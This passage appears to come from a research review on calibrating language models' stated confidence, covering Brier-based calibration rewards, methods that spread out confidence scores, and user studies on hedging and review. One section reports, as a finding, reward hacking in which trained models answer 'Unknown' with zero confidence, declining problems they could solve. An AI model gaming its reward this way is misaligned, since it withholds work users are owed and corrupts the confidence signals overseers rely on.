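When researchers stated a scoring rule in the prompt, commercial chatbots became somewhat more careful, while small open models hardly responded. Other researchers have built the scoring rule into training. Their experiments are also relevant to human feedback training, because they can show whether overconfidence comes from reinforcement learning itself or from the reward. If the same algorithm produces a well-calibrated model once the reward depends on confidence as well as correctness, the overconfidence came from the reward.

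### Why a Brier term makes true confidence pay

The usual RLVR reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the confidence a model states has no effect on it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $s$ between 0 and 1 after its answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

$$R = z - (s - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A right answer earns $2s - s^2$ and a wrong one $-s^2$, so if $c$ is the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward is

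$$c(2s - s^2) - (1-c)s^2 = c^2 - (s-c)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The first term grows with $c$, so it still pays to give the answer most likely to be right. Suppose that answer has a 60% chance:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.32 |
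| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The model does best by stating 60%. With a second answer that had a 40% chance of being right, the model could earn at most 0.16. Under a reward that is linear in $s$, such as PPO-C, the best choice would be either 0% or 100%.

The Brier term is closely related to the exam penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that averaging such an exam over many thresholds gives a reward that a model maximises, in expectation, by stating its true confidence. Stating 60% amounts to answering at every threshold below 60% and abstaining at every threshold above it. If an examiner draws the threshold $t$ at random with density $2(1-t)$, which favours low thresholds, a model that states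 confidence $s$ scores on average $2s - s^2$ for a right answer and $-s^2$ for a wrong one. Training with the Brier term therefore prepares a model for every threshold, and a user can choose one afterwards.

### Calibration rewards against ordinary RLVR

Damani and colleagues started from the base model Qwen2.5 7B, so no human feedback was involved. They trained it on either 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs, or 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They removed one or both of the required paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. For comparison, they trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict when the RLVR model was right.

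| Training data | Method | Accuracy, same domain | ECE, same domain | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
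| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLVR and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics | RLCR after SFT | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's ECE equaled one minus its accuracy and its AUROC was 0.50, as one would expect from a model that assigns full confidence to every answer. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03 and lost less than a percentage point of accuracy.

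Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) hurts calibration, but in their results it does so only outside the training domain. Within that domain, RLVR reduced expected calibration error (ECE) because the model got more answers right while its confidence stayed the same.

RLCR also improved discrimination, but by less. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69, and its Brier score was 0.21, down from 0.37 with RLVR. A model with the same accuracy that stated 62% confidence every time would have a Brier score of about 0.235. Most of the improvement in Brier score therefore came from stating the right overall level of confidence, and a smaller part came from distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

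The RLCR model wrote an analysis of its doubts before stating its confidence, but the reward improved its calibration much more than this analysis did. When the researchers asked the RLVR model for the same analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09, still far below the RLVR model's. Skipping the analysis also cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

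Outside the training domain, an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is still high. The RLCR model's confidence in competing answers to the same question added up to roughly 100% on HotpotQA but to more than 100% on other tests, so it still assigned too much total confidence to answers that contradicted one another.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model on factual questions with a reward of $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one, where $p$ is the stated confidence. This is the RLCR reward in another form. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. In a separate evaluation, they compared the method with simpler repairs:

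| Method | Exact-match accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| P(True) | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| SFT on confidence scores | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| Calibration reward | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Temperature scaling halved the expected calibration error (ECE), but the model was still more than 50% confident in most of its wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of that confidence but lowered accuracy by about three points. The calibration reward did better on ECE, confidence in wrong answers, and accuracy. It also left the model's internal representations almost unchanged, which suggests that training mostly taught the model to express uncertainty it already represented internally.

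The same work also trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a step. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. Under this scoring, using the marker gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 18% to 29%, but part of that gain comes from learning the format, because the untrained model had often failed to produce a final answer line.

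Confidence signals are useful when a system can look things up. Guo, Gu and colleagues let a program search for evidence when the first answer came with low confidence. The calibrated model triggered a search on 48% of questions and got 41.6% of all questions right. The original model, given the same confidence prompt, triggered a search on only 13% and got 21.8% right.

These experiments support Schulman's view that reinforcement learning can teach a model to express doubt. They also show that training with only a right-or-wrong checker, and no human raters, can make a model severely overconfident. Reinforcement learning does not have to cause overconfidence, but a reward that ignores stated confidence does not train a model to state it accurately.

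### Rewards that pay a model to give up

A calibration penalty is a bad reward on its own, because a model can satisfy it perfectly by always giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with the Brier score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their datasets. The same happened with the logarithmic score. By the end of such runs, the model might reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

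Adding a correctness reward prevents this only if the reward is large enough relative to the penalty. With a weight of $k$ on the Brier penalty, a model that states its true confidence earns on average

$$c - k\,c(1-c)$$

The model can give up on a question by deliberately answering wrong with 0% confidence, which earns a reward of zero. For $k = 1$, the expected reward for trying is $c^2$, which is never negative, so trying is always at least as good as giving up. For $k = 2$, it is $c(2c - 1)$, which is negative whenever $c$ is below 50%, so the model does better by giving up on those questions. With an equally weighted logarithmic penalty, giving up is better when $c$ is below about 65%.

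The table shows accuracy after training with some of these rewards, on the modified HotpotQA questions and on DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Tan and colleagues sorted both sets by difficulty.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 39.8% |
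| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 29.2% |

Tan and colleagues call this behaviour reward hacking, but for $k = 2$ it is also how a model should behave under a 50% abstention threshold. Someone who wants a model to decline questions it will probably miss might choose this reward on purpose. The DeepMath result would still be a failure by that standard, because a model that gets 53% of the easy problems right must have a better than even chance on some of them, yet it declined practically all of them. On another mathematics set, however, the double penalty reduced accuracy by almost nothing.

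The hybrid reward in the last row of the table is $s$ for a right answer and $s + \ln(1-s)$ for a wrong one. In theory, a model maximizes this reward by trying its best and reporting its true confidence. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under such rewards as largely similar to that under the correctness reward. This was true for most of them, but on DeepMath the hybrid lost 20 points on easy problems. Even if the best policy under a reward is a good one, training may not reach it.

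Rewards of this kind can also be designed to punish overconfidence more than underconfidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating either 40% or 80% instead of 60% lowers a model's average score by 0.04 points under the ordinary Brier term. Under the hybrid, stating 40% lowers it by 0.038 points and stating 80% lowers it by 0.077. Across three small chatbots, rewards that punished overstatement more heavily generally produced less overconfident models. A developer could use such rewards to counter the reward models' preference for confident answers.

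### Why stated confidence bunches at a few values

Even a well-designed reward can only act on confidence scores that the model produces during training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three open models before any calibration training. The models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers, and they gave high scores to wrong answers too. When the researchers trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, its scores still clustered at a few high values.

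The reason is that reinforcement learning changes the probability of a score in proportion to how often the model already uses it. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating score $i$, $u_i$ its expected reward, and $J$ the average reward over all scores, then the gradient on that score's logit is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and 50% in the other. Stating 50% scores much better, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.25 rather than 0.4525. But the gradient toward stating 50% is only 0.002, because the model rarely does so. If the model initially stated 50% in 30 cases out of 100, the gradient would be about 0.043, or 21 times as large.

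The RLCR model's confidence only partly followed difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but the model's average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning that spreads out the model's confidence scores before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that answer's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all its answers is still 60%. The training data contain equal numbers of answers at each target. The model learns the confidence scores for all of these answers but learns to imitate the reasoning only in the right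 ones.

| Training of Qwen3 8B | Accuracy, mathematics | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other domains | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 59.3% | 0.72 | 0.34 | 45.4% | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.73 | 0.32 | 43.9% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 46.4% | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.71 | 0.18 |

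The combination had the best calibration and discrimination, both in mathematics and elsewhere. CalibSFT also helped four other calibration methods, but used alone it made discrimination worse outside mathematics. Progress is still possible despite bunching. Wang and colleagues write that AUROC did not rise during RLCR training, but in their final tests it was clearly higher than in the starting model. Their results fit Schulman's proposal that imitation and reinforcement learning should do different parts of the work.

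Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trace the problem to having models state their confidence in sampled text. They measure the spread of the confidence scores as an effective number of values, which would be 3 for a model that stated 90%, 95% and 100% equally often. Three trained models, including one trained with RLCR, had effective numbers below ten. Sampling also adds random error. If a model states 40% half the time and 80% the other half for the same answer, its expected Brier score is 0.04 worse than if it always stated the average, 60%.

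Their method, CREDO, doesn't ask the model to write a number. It sets aside two tokens, one for high and one for low confidence, and computes

$$s = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high}) + P(\text{low})}$$

The confidence value can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Training can adjust it directly by following the slope of the squared error, without the model first having to produce a better number. Fan and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration than the competing methods on mathematics and code. But users see this confidence only if the product displays it, because it no longer appears in the model's text.

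### Repairing models after preference training

Many developers start from a chatbot that has already had preference training, so any fix for its calibration has to work on the finished model. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute the overconfidence of these models to preference collapse, in which a model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the raters did. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is right.

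The researchers' fix, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the chatbot to predict the letter of the right answer on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. It uses the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, which heavily penalizes confident errors. The researchers compared it with temperature scaling, first on questions from the same three datasets as the training questions and then on the ARC-Challenge science test, which they hadn't used in training.

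| Chatbot | ECE, same datasets: original / temperature scaling / fine-tuning | ECE, ARC-Challenge: original / temperature scaling / fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.20 / 0.11 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.07 / 0.07 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.14 / 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.02 / 0.03 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.16 / 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.13 / 0.12 / 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 / 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.13 / 0.10 / 0.04 |

Fine-tuning gave the lower error for all four chatbots on familiar datasets. On the new test, it was much better for two of them, about equal for Tülu 3 and slightly worse for Vicuna. Accuracy rose a little in every case. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned chatbots' replies to the originals' 46 to 62% of the time, so fine-tuning did little harm to the qualities that preference training had added. But the researchers trained and tested confidence only on single-letter answers, so the results are weak evidence about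 confidence in longer replies.

Xiao and colleagues call poor calibration after preference training a universal issue, but they chose these four chatbots for their notably poor calibration. They left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B chatbot, which had decent calibration in their tests, and used the more challenging Tülu version instead.

A second version of the method also trained the models to predict the text of the questions. It raised Tülu 3's accuracy from 62% to 83% on the familiar datasets but only from 78% to 80% on ARC-Challenge, so most of what the model learned seems specific to those datasets. Its ECE was 0.09, against 0.02 for the simpler version. Xiao and colleagues explain the higher error by saying that models above a certain accuracy can't be perfectly calibrated. But using a model's average accuracy as its confidence in every answer gives an ECE of zero without changing the answers,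 so this can't be a mathematical limit on ordinary calibration. It may be a limit on what this kind of fine-tuning achieves. When they trained on calibration error alone, the model moved towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy.

Two projects from 2024 changed the preference data used in training. In one, Cheng and colleagues trained assistants on data in which "I don't know" could be the better answer. Whether it is better depends on whether the particular model can answer the question correctly, so researchers first have to test the model on questions with known answers. Errors in that testing can train the model to decline questions it could have answered.

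LACIE, by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, used a speaker model that answers and a listener model that judges how confident the speaker sounds. The speaker's reward depended on that judgement. This method can train tone and phrasing as well as numerical confidence, and Tan and colleagues note that it led models to abstain when unsure. Rewarding acceptance alone would favour persuasive errors, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, so the training must also penalize the speaker when the listener accepts a wrong answer.

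### What trained confidence tracks on unfamiliar questions

Calibration training transfers only partly to unfamiliar tasks. RLCR lowered ECE on such tasks in both sets of experiments, but it remained at least twice as high as on familiar ones. Yax and colleagues (September 2026) offer an explanation, based on ten models they trained to predict their own accuracy. The models' confidence tracked how often they were right on questions close to the training data, but on other questions it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer.

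A model's consistency is often a reasonable guide to whether its answer is correct, because a model that is guessing tends to give different answers each time. But if the model repeats a misconception in ten attempts out of ten, its confidence will be high even though it is wrong. Probes of internal activations had the same weakness.

Preference training could make this worse, because sharpening makes a model's answers more consistent even when they are no more likely to be right. If a model's confidence is based on that consistency, its confidence would rise too. None of these experiments tested this by running the same calibration training before and after preference training.

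Moon ran into a related problem when training abstention thresholds, since one model learned which questions are hard in general but little about its own gaps. Wang and colleagues base their targets on the model's own success rate, which should help, but their method's predictions still became less accurate outside mathematics. Broader training data would make more questions similar to ones the model has practised on, but it wouldn't help with subjects where nobody can check the answers.

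### What human judgement can supply without an answer key

Almost all of these methods depend on known answers:

| Method | What the training needs |
|---|---|
| RLCR and similar rewards | Whether each sampled answer is right |
| CalibSFT | Whether each of 50 answers to every question is right |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | The right option for thousands of questions |
| Temperature scaling | Known answers for fitting one number |
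| "I don't know" preferences | Which questions the model gets wrong |
| LACIE | Whether the listener accepts an answer and whether it is right |
| Leng and colleagues' corrected reward models | Preferences between answers |

Only the last method can do without them, and it rewards confidence in whatever answers the raters preferred.

For legal advice, an essay or a research plan, a developer might replace the answer key with a person's verdict and keep the Brier term. The model would then learn to state how likely its answer is to seem right, the distortion described in the theory section, but a developer may be able to correct for it. Suppose raters accept 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the best stated confidence is

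$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.40 = 0.73$$

If experts check a sample thoroughly, the developer can estimate the two acceptance rates and undo the distortion: $(0.73 - 0.40)/(0.95 - 0.40) = 0.60$. This correction works only while the rates stay the same. The correctness part of the reward also increases when raters accept an answer, so training may make wrong answers more convincing. If raters come to accept 65% of wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did after RLHF, the model's stated confidence will be 83%, which the old correction will reduce only to 78%. The experts would have to keep checking new answers throughout training.

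People can also check smaller parts of an answer. Tan and colleagues describe a method that attaches a confidence score to each sentence of a long answer and rewards the score based on whether the sentence is judged factually correct. A rater who can't assess a whole medical explanation may be able to verify a dosage in it. Judging each sentence would also handle partly right answers, which a single right-or-wrong label can't describe. Mistakes in those judgments would still distort the model's confidence.

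Calibration training requires some human judgments that an answer key can't supply. A key can show that a model is right 70% of the time, but people have to decide whether 70% is enough to act on, because that depends on the harm an error would do. They also have to decide what counts as a good response when information is missing. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should state with full confidence that it lacks the information, or offer a guess with confidence near zero and explain what is missing. A reward that counts every abstention as a wrong answer already favours guessing.

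## Experiments with people who oversee and rely on AI answers

A model's estimate that an answer has a 70% chance of being right helps users only if they see it and it affects what they check. Most chatbots don't state a number, so people judge an answer's reliability by its wording, length and tone. If training has removed the signs of doubt, people overseeing the model have to find its errors without those cues. Nearly all the experiments on this used finished chatbots or scripted answers, so they can show how misplaced confidence harms users, but not how much of that confidence comes from human feedback training.

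### What people infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. In its experiments, 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the model's confidence from the probability of the chosen letter, and for trivia they used P(True).

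| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had a fairly useful signal of their own errors, but their explanations conveyed little of it to readers. People also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may partly explain this overestimate. The researchers sampled evenly across levels of model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63% of the questions right, so someone used to a more accurate chatbot would expect too much. Such expectations can't explain the low AUROC, though.

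In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

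Steyvers and colleagues suggest that human feedback training may produce overly convincing explanations because raters prefer long, detailed ones. They didn't test this, and they offer another possible cause. Once a model has committed to an answer, it may continue with text that supports it.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, using only the ratings where the two already matched. People's calibration and discrimination improved, but the accuracy of their own answers did not. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who are warned that an answer is doubtful still need knowledge or another source to find a better one.

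### How people read plain statements and hedges

The 2023 paper *Relying on the Unreliable* found that chatbots expressed certainty or doubt in only 5% of their answers unless the prompt encouraged it. In an experiment on how people interpret such phrases, 25 participants saw questions about capital cities with only the beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time after an expression of certainty and just as often after a plain statement, so a chatbot that never hedges sounds certain about everything. After a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

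Three further groups of 25 played 50 rounds each and learned after every round whether they had decided well. When the phrases always matched the answers' correctness, players made the right decision 97% of the time. In another group, the chatbot expressed certainty about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Players scored 76% in the miscalibrated rounds and only 86% in the calibrated ones. In the third group, it expressed uncertainty about five right answers, and players scored 66% and then recovered to 98%. Overconfidence harmed players' decisions for longer than underconfidence did. The groups were small, and the researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless players.

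*I'm Not Sure, But...* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test with 404 people. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resource they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were wrong on four of the questions.

| What participants saw | Agreement with the AI's answer | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
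| Half the answers hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half the answers hedged impersonally ("It's not clear, but...") | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy, while the effects of impersonal hedges were too small to be sure of. The group without AI did best. Its participants did their own internet searches for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged AI answers.

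The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It only made people more cautious, which was useful because half the answers were wrong. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. At those rates, random hedging would lower people's overall accuracy with any system that is right more than about 74% of the time. This threshold is rough because it comes from an exploratory analysis.

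First-person hedges also made participants less willing to use the system again. Their average willingness was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges. If raters react as these users did, human feedback will train a model to drop the phrases that made people more accurate.

Hedges are more useful when they appear on wrong answers and not on right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this with an AI partner whose statements people could accept or reject. Hedging all the wrong statements and none of the right ones cut acceptance of the wrong ones from 59% to 34%, with no significant effect on the right ones. The study also tested less accurate hedges, only 69% of which fell on wrong statements. These cut acceptance of the hedged wrong statements from 57% to 41%, which wasn't statistically significant, and of the hedged right ones from 87% to 49%.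 At those rates, out of 100 hedged statements, people would accept about 11 fewer wrong ones but also about 11 or 12 fewer right ones, so a developer who adds hedges without making the AI better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones may gain nothing.

### How many errors a limited review can find

People who oversee AI systems usually can't check every answer. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 200. The reviewer could choose answers at random, start with those where the model's confidence is lowest, or read the explanations and check the answers that seem doubtful.

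| How the reviewer picks 200 answers | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|
| At random | about 20 |
| Least confident first, when 70% of errors have low confidence | 70 |
| Least confident first, when most errors are confident | 10 |
| By personal impression, with an AUROC of 0.6 | about 38 |

The last row uses the fact that if a signal only sorts answers into "check" and "don't check", its AUROC is $(1 + h - f)/2$, where $h$ is the share of wrong answers it sends for review and $f$ is the share of right answers it sends. In the second row, $h$ is 70% and $f$ is 130 out of 900, or about 14%, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. GPT-4o mini's internal confidence had a similar AUROC on trivia. People's impressions in the same experiments had an AUROC of about 0.6, which would put about 38 errors among the answers sent for review.

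Only the order of the confidence scores matters for this purpose, so scores that are too high are just as useful to the reviewer if their order stays the same. If the model is more confident in its errors than in its right answers, as in the third row, confidence-guided review is worse than random review.

A reviewer might not notice this. Finding 10 errors in 200 answers suggests an error rate of 5%, but the 800 unreviewed answers contain 90 errors, a rate of about 11%. The reviewer can test for the problem by checking some answers at random. Suppose the reviewer checks the 150 least confident answers and a random sample of 50 from the rest. If errors are spread evenly within each group, the reviewer finds about 55 errors when confidence is informative, down from 70, and about 13 when it isn't. In the second case, the random sample will usually have a higher error rate than the low-confidence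 answers, which reveals the problem, although with samples this small the reviewer may need several batches to be sure.

### Alternatives to the model's own confidence

If a model's confidence doesn't reveal its errors, developers can look for another signal or require a review that ignores confidence. Each option misses different errors:

| Remedy | What it needs | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
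| Agreement among repeated samples | Several answers to each question | Errors the model repeats |
| Independent checker | A second model, a program or a reference source | Errors the checker shares or can't test |
| Conformal prediction | Known answers to similar questions | An agreed share of errors, and more if the questions change |
| Compulsory review | People's time | Errors outside its scope, and errors the reviewer doesn't notice |

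Repeated sampling is the easiest to add, and it improved the scores of all four commercial chatbots in Kalai and colleagues' test. But if a model repeats 60 of its 100 errors in every sample, disagreement among the samples can reveal at most the other 40. Sharpening can hide even more errors, as it may have done in Huang and colleagues' post-trained models.

A checker can catch a repeated error if it has different information. A program that runs code or searches a reliable database has more independent information than another chatbot trained on much the same text. If the two chatbots share 40 of the 100 errors, the second will approve those 40 however carefully it checks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also warn that using a miscalibrated model as a judge biases the results. A checker therefore needs its own test on questions with known answers.

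Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee even when the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. The method returns a set of possible answers, large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A developer takes $n$ multiple-choice questions with known answers and calculates a score for each:

$$s_i = 1 - p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the right option. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$, called $q$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted failure rate. For each new question, the system keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least $1-q$.

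With 99 questions and a failure rate of 10%, $q$ is the 90th lowest score. If $q$ is 0.85, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 15%. If the model splits its probability 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% over four options, two remain, and the system asks a person to choose. If the split is 90%, 5%, 3% and 2%, one remains, and the system goes ahead. The guarantee holds because the score of a new question of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so it is no higher than $q$ at least 90% of the time.

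KnowNo, a 2023 system from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, used this method to decide when a robot should ask for help. A language model proposed several next actions and gave each a probability. The robot acted alone only if a single option remained. If a person told it to put "the bowl" in a microwave and there was a metal bowl and a plastic one, it could ask which bowl the person meant.

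The guarantee holds even when the model is overconfident, but the method becomes less useful. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and gives the right option a probability below 1% whenever it is wrong. To keep the right option in 90% of sets, the system has to include options with probabilities below 1%. Many sets will then contain several options, so the system will keep asking for help.

The guarantee also covers only the average over many questions. In the review example, a 90% guarantee would permit 100 failures in 1,000 answers, which is no better than the system's error rate without review. The failure rate can be much higher in a subject where the model does badly if the model does better in others. The guarantee no longer applies if users start asking different kinds of questions, and the fitted abstention threshold in Moon's experiments has the same weakness. Essays and long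 explanations have no fixed list of options for the guarantee to cover.

Compulsory review does not depend on any signal from the model. An organization might have a person check every drug dose or every rejected loan, whatever confidence the model states. If 100 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, errors are spread evenly, and the rule covers 200 answers, the reviewer will see about 20 errors, the same as with random selection. But the organization can write the rule to cover the answers where a mistake would do the most harm.

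### Reviewers who trust fluent answers

Reviewers can miss errors even in the answers they check. Wen and colleagues' evaluators caught 59% of a model's wrong answers before RLHF and 35% afterwards. Better confidence signals don't remove this problem, since they affect which answers people check more than how well people judge them.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that an unhelpful model persuaded participants 61% of the time when they weren't confident of their own answer. Persuasion fell to 21%, not significantly above chance, only when participants were very confident and also received feedback showing that the model was consistently unhelpful. Without feedback, models changed people's minds 89% of the time when they started out unsure and 44% when they started out confident. Most oversight happens without quick feedback, and people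 tend to consult chatbots about things they are unsure of.

A chatbot that guesses can also make its users less willing to abstain. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to AI advice that was usually wrong said "I don't know" less often and felt more confident, but were less accurate. Without a reward for accuracy, they answered more questions than a group without AI access and got fewer right, so the advice must have led them to give wrong answers to some questions they would otherwise have got right. Paying for accuracy made people consult the AI less and override it more, but much of the effect remained.

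Designers have tried to counter this by displaying uncertainty in more detail. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, half of whose answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting on individual words.

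| Display | Agreement with the AI | Answers with a web search | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 34% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | no significant change | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 67% | 25% | 65% |
| Individual words | 73% | no significant change | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more, and scoring the steps made them search less. Searching less could be reasonable if the scores were a good guide to errors, but Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used ordinary uncertainty estimates, which are often overconfident. Some participants may have relied on the display instead of checking. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a well-calibrated display.

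Other designs change how often people follow advice but have little effect on how well they tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time, and its advice was presented in two ways. People followed 67.8% of the right advice with the first presentation and 77.4% with the second, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Appropriate decisions, meaning right advice followed or wrong advice overridden, still rose from about 62% to 67% because most of the advice was right. If the AI had been right only half the time, both presentations would have led to appropriate decisions about 56% of the time. An organization worried about rare but serious errors might reasonably prefer the first presentation, despite its lower overall score.

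Warnings have had mixed results. In an experiment with 400 people, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally didn't make reliance more appropriate, and some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have. *PaperTrail* (2026), which reviews similar designs, is more favourable to simple disclaimers but adds that the other two often take extra time.

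Whether a confidence display helps also depends on what people think the number means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users about a percentage shown beside an answer. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its work. Even a calibrated 70% can mislead someone who thinks it means that 70% of the text is true. In the researchers' experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources had a small effect on first impressions, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

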